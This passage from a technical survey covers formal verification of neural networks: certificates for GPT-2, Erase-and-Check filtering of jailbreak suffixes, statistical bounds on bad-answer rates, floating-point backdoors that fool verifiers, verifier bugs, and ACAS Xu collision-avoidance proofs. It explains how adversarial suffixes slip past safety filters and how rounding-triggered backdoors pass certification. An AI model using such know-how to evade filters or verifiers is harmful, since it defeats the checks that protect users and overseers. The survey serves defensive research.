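The point $c$ is the center, and each $\beta_j$ stands for one source of uncertainty. Unlike plain intervals, the zonotope records when two values in the network depend on the same $\beta_j$.

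*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to the entire smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights. The method tries to prove that the model's most likely next token stays the same for every change to the embeddings within a given radius. Checking all 50,257 possible tokens in detail would take too much computation, so it checks only the leading candidates in detail and uses a cruder bound for the rest. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 text samples.

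Those 20 certificates aren't full proofs, because the method multiplies part of its calculation by a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. They raised the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 to eliminate false certificates, which lowered the share of samples certified from 54 to 40 percent. With the higher factor, they found no false certificate in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. That is good evidence, but it comes from testing, and a sound verifier would not need it. The radius of 0.002 is also so small that the region probably contains no second ordinary word.

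GPT-2 is tiny compared with the language models people use in 2026, the largest of which have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", and they analyze GPT-2 one layer at a time. Ladner and colleagues describe how the text tasks in the 2026 verification competition avoid this problem. Before the task begins, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that receives the list.

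Developers could try to build a limit on how fast outputs can change into the model itself, as Hu and colleagues did for pictures. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, think this would reduce the model's capability too much. A low limit forces attention to spread its weight thinly over many tokens, while a capable model often has to pick out a single one.

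### Certificates against a limited number of edits

Robustness can also be defined without embeddings, by requiring that the answer stay the same after anyone replaces, adds or removes up to a stated number of tokens. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about a million ways to replace one token, few enough to run the model on all of them, but about 480 billion ways to replace two. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may, in the worst case, have to try every input that the claim covers. A claim about all texts of exactly ten tokens would cover about 10^47 inputs.

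According to *NLP Verification* (2024), most work on text has used interval bounds, zonotopes or smoothing to cover many edited texts at once, and much of it covers only word replacement. Adding or removing a word is harder because it shifts every later word.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, extended certificates to such edits. They showed that a one-layer transformer can process a text one token at a time, like the recurrent networks that came before transformers. This works because attention is a weighted average, which a program can update with each token by keeping two running totals. A verifier can then bound the totals after each token instead of analyzing every edited text from the start. Their method certified a high share of test inputs for the models they trained with it, but the step-by-step result is for transformers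 with one layer, and GPT-2 has 12 layers.

Smoothing also has a version for text, which hides words instead of adding noise. For example, a classifier for 100-word texts can vote on many copies of a text, each showing only ten words chosen at random. If an attacker replaces five words, about 58 percent of the copies show none of them, so the attacker can change at most the other 42 percent of the votes. If at least 95 percent of the copies originally voted for one label, that label keeps at least 53 percent and still wins, whichever five words the attacker chose. With six replaced words, 95 percent is no longer enough to guarantee this. The method works for a network of any size, but the network has to give the right answer from a tenth of the words, which may be enough to recognize a sports report but is rarely enough to understand an instruction. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts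 models, a common design for large language models in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks.

For chatbots, the best-known certificate of this kind covers a filter placed in front of the model. Kumar and colleagues' Erase-and-Check is meant to stop attacks in which someone adds a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the filter no longer flags it. The system deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20, and runs the filter on the full text and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system refuses. When an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system is guaranteed to refuse if the filter flags that request on its own. This guarantee doesn't depend on the language model behind the filter, so it holds for a model of any size.

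Protecting against additions elsewhere in the text requires more checks. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter has to check 1,811 versions of the prompt. If the 20 tokens can be scattered, there are more than 10^20 versions. More checks also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand. If its mistakes on different versions were independent, it would flag 84 percent of harmless prompts after 1,811 checks. The true figure should be lower, because the versions resemble each other and the mistakes would overlap.

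*Vertex-Softmax* classifies Erase-and-Check as a certificate for a wrapper, meaning the software around a model. The theorem guarantees nothing about a harmful request that the filter fails to recognize in its plain form. It also does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or splits it over several messages, or a model that gives a harmful answer to an innocent question.

### Bounds on how often a model answers badly

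A tester can also bound the rate of bad answers instead of covering every input. The tester draws prompts at random from a defined distribution, judges the answers and calculates an upper limit for the share of bad ones. If two answers out of 1,000 are bad, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.63 percent. The calculation is the same whatever the model's size, and the tester needs no access to its weights. *Vertex-Softmax* cites 2025 work by Chaudhary and colleagues among the statistical guarantees over distributions of prompts. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) recommends statistical methods for large language models because exact verification takes too much computation.

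The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. A tester who fills in templates such as "Write a reference for [name]" learns how the model handles those templates, but real users may write different things. The result also depends on how the answers are judged. When there are thousands of answers, another program usually judges them, and the certified figure is the rate of answers that this program marks as bad. If the program misses half of the biased answers, the true rate could be about twice as high.

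A bound on the error rate for single messages doesn't directly give one for whole conversations. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 0.5 percent of single messages. If mistakes in different turns were independent, about 9.5 percent of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one. But they aren't independent, because each answer becomes part of the next input and a user can build on an earlier mistake. A tester therefore has to sample whole conversations and specify how the simulated user responds.

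Sometimes a program can calculate the rate for a single prompt instead of estimating it. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree with a probability on each branch. The full tree is too large to check, so the tool keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, or when it has kept a maximum number, such as three. It then calculates the exact probability, within this smaller tree, that the model produces, for example, a reply that mentions men more often than women.

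The tool's results are exact only for the part of the tree it keeps. If each step keeps 90 percent of the probability, the tree covers 35 percent of the probability for ten-token replies and 12 percent for 20-token replies. It covers even less where three tokens add up to less than 90 percent. The tool records the missing probability separately, so a user can see how much was left out. But even if it finds no biased ten-token reply, such replies could still make up as much as 65 percent of the model's ten-token output.

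Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a limited number of states that existing tools can analyze. Their statistical test uses samples to decide, with a stated confidence, whether the model's outputs have nearly the same probabilities as the automaton's. If the differences in probability add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over all texts, and the automaton never produces a forbidden phrase, the model produces one with a probability of at most $\varepsilon/2$. Such an automaton is hard to find. Their theory covers transformers with one layer, and their procedure needs a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a length of two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

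### When someone chooses the input

Erase-and-Check supports a statement of the form "no input in this set causes a failure". A test on random prompts supports "at most this share of inputs drawn in this way causes a failure". In symbols, with $B$ for the set of inputs that cause a failure, the two claims are

$$B \cap D = \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in B] \le q,$$

where $D$ is a set of inputs and $Q$ is a way of drawing them at random. If users really do send prompts in the way that $Q$ describes, the second claim is useful. A company that handles a million prompts a day and has a limit of 0.1 percent can expect no more than about 1,000 failures a day, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

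An attacker doesn't have to draw prompts from $Q$. If one prompt in a million makes the model explain how to build a weapon, a 0.1 percent limit on the failure rate holds by a wide margin, but someone who knows such a prompt can send it every time. Finding a prompt that causes a failure may not be difficult either. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, someone who draws prompts from $Q$ has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure within 1,000 attempts, and over 99 percent within 5,000. Attackers who learn from each answer should need fewer attempts, and they can publish what they find.

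A statistical limit $q$ on the failure rate under $Q$ can still be useful when prompts are chosen differently, if we know how much their probabilities can change. Suppose no prompt becomes more than $k$ times as likely as it was under $Q$. Then the failure rate is at most $kq$. If $q$ is 0.1 percent and $k$ is 10, the failure rate is at most 1 percent. But for an attacker who always sends the same prompt, $k$ is one divided by the probability of that prompt under $Q$. If $Q$ chooses evenly among a million prompts, $k$ is a million, and the limit is useless because $kq$ is far above 100 percent.

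Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it gives a guarantee against attackers because the system adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the picture. The attacker therefore does not control what the network receives. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, and the theorem limits how many votes such a shift can change. Testing a chatbot on sampled prompts gives no such guarantee, because the attacker writes the text that the model reads.

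## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

Most neural-network verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation to fit. A certificate can therefore be valid for the real-number network but false for the network that actually runs. The verifier that produced the certificate may also have bugs.

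### Rounding and the order of addition

Single precision, a common 32-bit format, stores 24 binary digits. Above $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ changes nothing. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums like these to show that the order of operations matters:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

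In double precision, which stores 53 binary digits, both sums equal 1.

Each unit of a network adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and even how many inputs the machine handles at once. When many processor cores share the work, the order can change from one run to the next. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, counting different groupings. In an ordinary network, the results differ only slightly, but this matters if an input lies very close to the point where the label changes. The differences also matter if someone has built the network to magnify them.

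### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to use rounding error to defeat verifiers. A complete verifier certifies a network up to the true limit, which leaves no margin for error. Jia and Rinard looked for images whose distance from the nearest label change was almost exactly the certified radius, so that rounding alone could change the label of an image within that radius. They were also concerned about people who use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

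In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a special input triggers. A verifier declared these networks robust because of rounding errors in its own solver. Szász and colleagues built a backdoor that is triggered by the machine running the network. They added a small detector to a classifier of handwritten digits. One version of the detector computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which gives different results in single and double precision, and uses the result as a switch for the network's behavior. The network classifies 98.11 percent of the test images correctly with the switch in one position and 0.11 percent in the other.

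Other detectors respond to the order of addition. The one that is hardest to catch adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{24}$ and subtracts it. The result is 512 in that order, but if $2^{24}$ is added first, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. With a detector that is easier to catch, a network on a graphics processor got 0.11 percent of the images right when they arrived one at a time and 98.11 percent when they arrived in batches of ten.

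Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers. All eight certified images despite the precision switch and despite the hardest order switch, although the order switch never activated in any of the eight computing environments the team tried. Having the verifier calculate exactly would not help, because its result would still describe the network on paper rather than the one that runs.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding in the running network can make a certificate false, even when the certifier is itself formally verified and calculates in exact fractions. The certifier issues Lipschitz certificates, which usually understate how robust a network is and so leave some margin for rounding error. Murray still found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.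 A search at the radii people normally use found none.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and having the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost exactly cancel, and the certificates barely change. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences before the subtraction. The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images, of which at least 24 were false. The same change produced at least 370 false certificates for a CIFAR-10 classifier, or 7.9 percent of those issued.

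Rounding is therefore a minor concern for developers who trained a network themselves and run it in single precision. But a certificate that ignores rounding gives little protection to developers who got their network from someone they don't trust.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs built for speed, and some of their mistakes are unrelated to rounding. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof can go unnoticed unless someone knows of an input that violates the property.

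In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify planted inputs by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They attacked each network from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps from each, and with a standard collection of other attacks. They kept the 206 planted inputs that no attack had found. A verifier that certifies the region around one of these inputs has made a mistake.

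Three of the four verifiers they tested did so. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that moves a window across an image and outputs the average at each position. They used the same software library, which wrongly assumed that each window begins where the last one ends. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted inputs in three other networks, and its developers could only guess at the cause.

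The shared bug also makes agreement between verifiers weaker evidence than it seems, much as shared failures weaken a vote among separately written programs.

The 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track:

| Tool | Answers accepted as correct | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
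|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck, had none.

The last column counts both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate is an early prototype by a single developer, who reported a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The competition accepted none of Agate's counterexamples, so most of its 955 failures were probably invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

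A low count doesn't show that a tool is sound either. If a tool claims to have proved a property and no other tool finds a valid counterexample, the competition accepts the proof. SobolBox had only two failures, but its developer says its proofs are unsound by design because they rely on a search that can miss the network's worst output. Some tasks have answers known in advance, and the organizers plan to explore using those answers in future scoring.

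### When a counterexample counts

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a pixel's value may be at most 0.1, and a tool reports a misclassified image in which it is 0.10001. The old rule could accept this image as a counterexample even if another tool had correctly proved the property for every value up to 0.1, so both tools could receive credit for contradictory answers.

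Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. The organizers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the outputs violate the property, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof. If they miss a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

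Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict still depends on the implementation when an input is very close to the boundary. The organizers' own run also rounds, so another library version or processor could produce a different verdict. Fixing the environment makes the verdict repeatable, but it doesn't make that environment's rounding the correct one. A file of weights doesn't determine the order of the additions, so it doesn't define a single floating-point function.

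### Allowing for rounding

Murray's solution is to keep the certificate for the network on paper and demand a larger margin. If $\hat m(c)$ is the margin that the machine computes at the chosen input $c$, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin on paper and $\varepsilon$ is the radius, the certificate requires

$$\hat m(c) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{center}} - E_{\text{nearby}} > 0$$

for every competing label. $E_{\text{center}}$ limits the rounding error in the margin at $c$, and $E_{\text{nearby}}$ limits it at every input within the radius. The argument needs both because $L$ applies only on paper. It goes from the computed margin at $c$ to the margin on paper, moves to a nearby input, and then returns to the margin that the machine would compute there.

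For a sum of $n$ products, the rounding error is at most

$$(1 + u)^n - 1$$

times the sum of the products' sizes, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero. In single precision, $u$ is $2^{-24}$. The limit holds for every order of addition, so the certifier doesn't have to look for the worst order, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. But it assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, which makes it pessimistic. For the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is only 0.018 percent in single precision. In a 16-bit format with $u = 2^{-11}$, it is about 350 percent, which makes the limit useless.

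Murray measured how much certified accuracy this costs in single precision. The last column uses an additional run in double precision to measure some of the rounding instead of assuming the worst:

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
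| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Each certificate takes milliseconds on a laptop. In double precision, allowing for rounding does not reduce certified accuracy, but with 16-bit numbers, which many large networks use, the method certifies nothing. It also covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, need no rounding. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

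Older verifiers that account for rounding lose more certified accuracy. GPUPoly, for example, kept only 7.3 percent of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in single precision, even though Murray counted less rounding error than actually occurs. Another approach is to translate the network into C and use a verifier for ordinary programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino and colleagues, 2025) tests such verifiers on networks with up to 170,000 weights, but according to Murray, the verifiers solved few of the tasks.

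### Proofs that a separate program can check

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a network verifier, like a proof assistant, can leave the checking to a smaller program, so people need to verify only the checker.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, built a verifier of this kind. Its proofs work by contradiction, and the two-input network from the earlier comparison of bounding methods shows how. At radius 0.5, $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and $x_2$ at least 0. Suppose that some input in the box has a margin $m$ of zero or less. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the network's equations give

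$$m - 2x_2 - 0.1 = 0,$$

but the left side is at most −0.1, so this is impossible. If $x_1 < x_2$, they give

$$m - x_1 - x_2 - 0.1 = 0,$$

and the left side is at most −0.6. The proof file lists the cases and the numbers by which to multiply the network's equations before adding them up. The checker repeats this arithmetic with exact fractions and confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

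In tests on networks with up to about 1,000 units, more than 99 percent of PICID's proofs were valid. PICID once wrongly reported that a property held, but its proof contained a step marked as unproved, which showed where the mistake might be. The checker also rejected two other invalid proofs.

Writing proofs in the standard format added 18 to 60 percent to Marabou's verification time for properties that hold. PICID, which builds on Marabou, also avoids some fast methods that leading verifiers use, because those methods' results are harder to prove. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance tasks, PICID proved 110 properties in about ten minutes each, and checking a proof took another 17 minutes on average. The checker accepted 98 of the proofs, found a gap in one and ran out of time or memory on 11. NeuralSAT proved 135 properties in little more than a minute each, but its checker confirmed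 only 58 of them and itself uses floating-point arithmetic.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that a proof can grow exponentially with the number of units, because it has to cover every case. PICID's proofs also don't cover the simplifications it makes before the search begins. Its checker is much smaller than PICID but has not been formally verified, and the only formally verified checker for such proofs handles only small networks. The competition's organizers call mandatory proofs a long-term goal.

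Even a perfectly checked proof of this kind describes the network as defined mathematically, not as it runs on a computer. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) acknowledges that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical implementation.

### Replacing floating-point numbers

Jia and Rinard suggested using quantized networks to avoid the problem. These networks store values as whole numbers on a coarse scale, and adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

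A proof about the original network doesn't automatically carry over to a version that uses a coarser number scale, so developers have to convert the network first and then certify the converted version. The conversion can make the network less accurate. Rounding to the coarse scale after each layer also turns the ReLU's straight segments into staircases, so a verifier has to widen its bounds or track every step. Binarized networks use the coarsest scale, with only two values, which reduces verification to pure logic. Isac and colleagues cite a verifier for binarized networks that already produces reliably checkable proofs.

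### How far this is from a verified kernel

The seL4 proofs cover the machine instructions, whereas a typical network certificate covers only the mathematical function. Anyone relying on the certificate has to assume that the verifier is correct, that rounding doesn't matter, and that the libraries, compiler and processor used to run the network work correctly. Users of seL4 have to trust the processor too, but not the compiler.

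Most of these gaps are engineering problems. Independent checkers can remove the need to trust the verifier, and Murray's method already accounts for rounding in one simple type of network. The code that runs a network is ordinary software with an exact specification for how it must multiply, add and round. In 2026, AI systems proved that much larger programs met their specifications. A proof for the network's code would need an accurate model of the graphics processor, and it would hold only while operators kept to the software and settings it assumes.

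Size is a harder obstacle because a large network can have more cases than any checker can handle, and its worst-case rounding limits in 16-bit arithmetic are too loose to be useful. Developers can switch to double precision or whole numbers, but calculations will then be slower or accuracy may drop. Better engineering may reduce these drawbacks, but verification will still be NP-complete.

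## What does a proof about a network say about the aircraft it steers?

Even if engineers close these gaps and a proof holds for a network exactly as it runs, people still need to know that an aircraft it steers won't hit anything. Researchers have studied the difference between proving a property of the network and showing that the aircraft is safe mainly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

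ACAS Xu advises the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its designers modeled how two aircraft are likely to move, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an experimental replacement made up of 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

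Each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) has its own network. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, its direction $\theta$ from the ownship's nose, its heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to either side. The option with the lowest score becomes the new advice.

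### Proofs about single decisions

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. With distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, it requires

$$\rho \ge 55{,}948,\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145,\; v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}} \le 1500,$$

where $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict". The formula doesn't restrict the angles, so it covers intruders in every direction and on every heading. The team proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours of computing time, and ran out of time on the other four.

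Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying toward the ownship. With angles in radians, it requires

$$\begin{aligned} &1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\; |\theta| \le 0.06,\; \psi \ge 3.10,\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \\ &\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}} > \min_j s_j. \end{aligned}$$

In words, the network must advise some turn. The team proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it.

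Unlike a certificate for one photograph, each of these properties covers a whole type of encounter. The properties are stated in units a pilot would use, so an expert can judge whether each one makes sense.

The properties can be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the developers later decided that the behavior was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank another turn higher. Property 8 exposed a real fault, an input for which a network's output differed from the table. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition still used the ten properties as test tasks.

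### Why correct decisions are not enough

In aviation, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter that property 3 covers therefore ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. Property 5, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left, covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, which are already within the 500-foot threshold.

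Such proofs rule out some gross errors, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of decisions. A network that alternated between left and right turns could satisfy property 3 at every step and still leave the ownship on almost the same course.

Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires analyzing the closed loop, which is the controller together with the physical system it acts on. Let $s_t$ be the state of the encounter after $t$ seconds, including both aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the previous advice. If $N$ is the network and $F$ describes how the aircraft move during one second, then

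$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, N(s_t)).$$

The aircraft are safe if no starting state ever leads to a near mid-air collision, at any time $t$.

Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of single encounters. A forward analysis starts with a set of states and determines which advice the network could give anywhere in the set. It calculates where the aircraft could be one second later under each piece of advice, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets includes a near mid-air collision, the aircraft are safe. As with Astrée, some alarms are false, because the sets include extra states that the aircraft can't reach, and these accumulate from step to step.

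In 2019, researchers used a forward analysis to prove safety for a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with each aircraft's speed fixed. The analysis took 227 hours of processor time.

### Tracing collisions backward

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from the collisions and let both speeds vary. They made five assumptions that favor the system:

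- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship's speed is also constant, and it receives new advice every second.
- It turns at exactly the advised rate.
- It follows the advice immediately.
- The sensors are perfect.

They also changed the system so that it rounds the state before the network receives it. Positions, for example, were rounded to steps of 500 feet and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only a limited number of different inputs, so a program can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its layers. The analysis had five steps:

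1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small pieces by position, speeds, heading and previous advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Run the network on the rounded versions of those states, and discard the ones where it would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If a state remains in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, an encounter that starts there ends in a collision.
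5. Replay that encounter with the original network, without rounding.

They found real failures of the original networks within a minute. In one, the ownship (the aircraft receiving the advice) is flying at 114 feet per second, and an intruder is catching up at 1,100 feet per second, close to the speed of sound. The published starting positions imply that the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. But the system advises a right turn and keeps the ownship turning into the intruder's path, and about a minute after the start the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

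Another failure involves a much slower intruder and takes 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction passes directly behind the ownship, and the input $\theta$ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At the same moment, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.

Testing would have missed many of these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal altitude, each batch of 1.5 million contained about 17 near mid-air collisions. In 100 batches, none of the collisions involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward analysis found one at 882.

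Some of these speed combinations must be rare, but they lie within the system's intended operating range. The failures are also stronger evidence against the system because they occur under favorable assumptions, which rule out a slow pilot or a noisy sensor as the cause.

The same assumptions weaken a proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved safety for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could in principle pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

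### Is the table itself safe?

A network that copies a table perfectly also copies the table's mistakes. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the table for a related system, ACAS X for airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They worked with the system's developers during its design.

The table was too large to verify directly, so they calculated a safe region for each piece of advice, meaning all the situations in which following the advice prevents a collision. Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 seconds, and from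 then on it has climbed at least

$$h(t) = 25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.05} \approx 25t - 39 \text{ feet.}$$

The ownship is 100 feet higher about 5.6 seconds after the advice. If the intruder is at the ownship's original altitude and the aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet per second, the advice is safe only if it comes when they are more than about 6,050 feet apart. This distance includes the 500 feet that must remain between them when the ownship reaches the required height. Other versions of the model allow the pilot up to five seconds to react.

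The team then proved that staying within safe regions prevents collisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a compact form of the theorem, which with $C$ for the safe region is

$$(init \wedge C) \rightarrow [((advisory;\, ?C \,\cup\, skip);\, acc;\, motion)^*]\; nocol.$$

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, the system either issues new advice that passes the test $?C$ or leaves the old advice in place (*skip*). The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advice, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds. This is a hybrid-systems proof because it combines separate decisions with continuous motion. It covers every moment of the flight, and a theorem prover checked it.

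Finally, the team compared the safe regions with the advice at the table's stored points. They proved parts of the table safe, but found other situations in which following the advice could lead to a near mid-air collision, and reported these to the developers. Advice that fails this check does not always lead to a collision, because the system may issue better advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extends the proofs to advice that is safe only if the system corrects it in time, and reports further unexpected behavior.

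These proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently. It identifies conditions under which the ownship always has a maneuver that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more maneuverable.

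The proofs also assume that pilots follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the older collision-avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

Transferring such a result to a network requires proving that the network gives the same advice as the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems by running the network on every point of the table. The best networks get at least 97 percent of the points right, and a small extra table stores the correct advice for the rest. During flight, the system checks the extra table before using the network. Together, the network and extra table use almost a thousand times less memory than the original table for one system and more than ten times less for the other.

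It matches the original table at every stored point, but this alone guarantees nothing about situations between the points. The tables for the full systems are also up to 10,000 times larger.

A network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the table into a logical structure that represents it exactly. Verifying a property then means checking whether two sets overlap, which doesn't require a special network verifier.

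### When the controller sees through a camera

The ACAS Xu networks receive five meaningful numbers, but a network that steers by camera receives thousands of pixel values. To prove anything about the closed loop, researchers need to know which images the camera could produce at each position of the aircraft, and no formula describes those images.

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system uses a network to estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a small controller for the similar task of taxiing down a runway. The controller's network estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the center line and its heading error $\theta$, and a simple rule turns these into a steering angle.

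The team replaced the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. It receives $p$, $\theta$ and two further numbers $z$, which stand for other differences between images, such as whether a center-line dash is visible. Joined to the controller, it forms a single network with four inputs:

$$(p, \theta, z) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{image} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{steering angle}.$$

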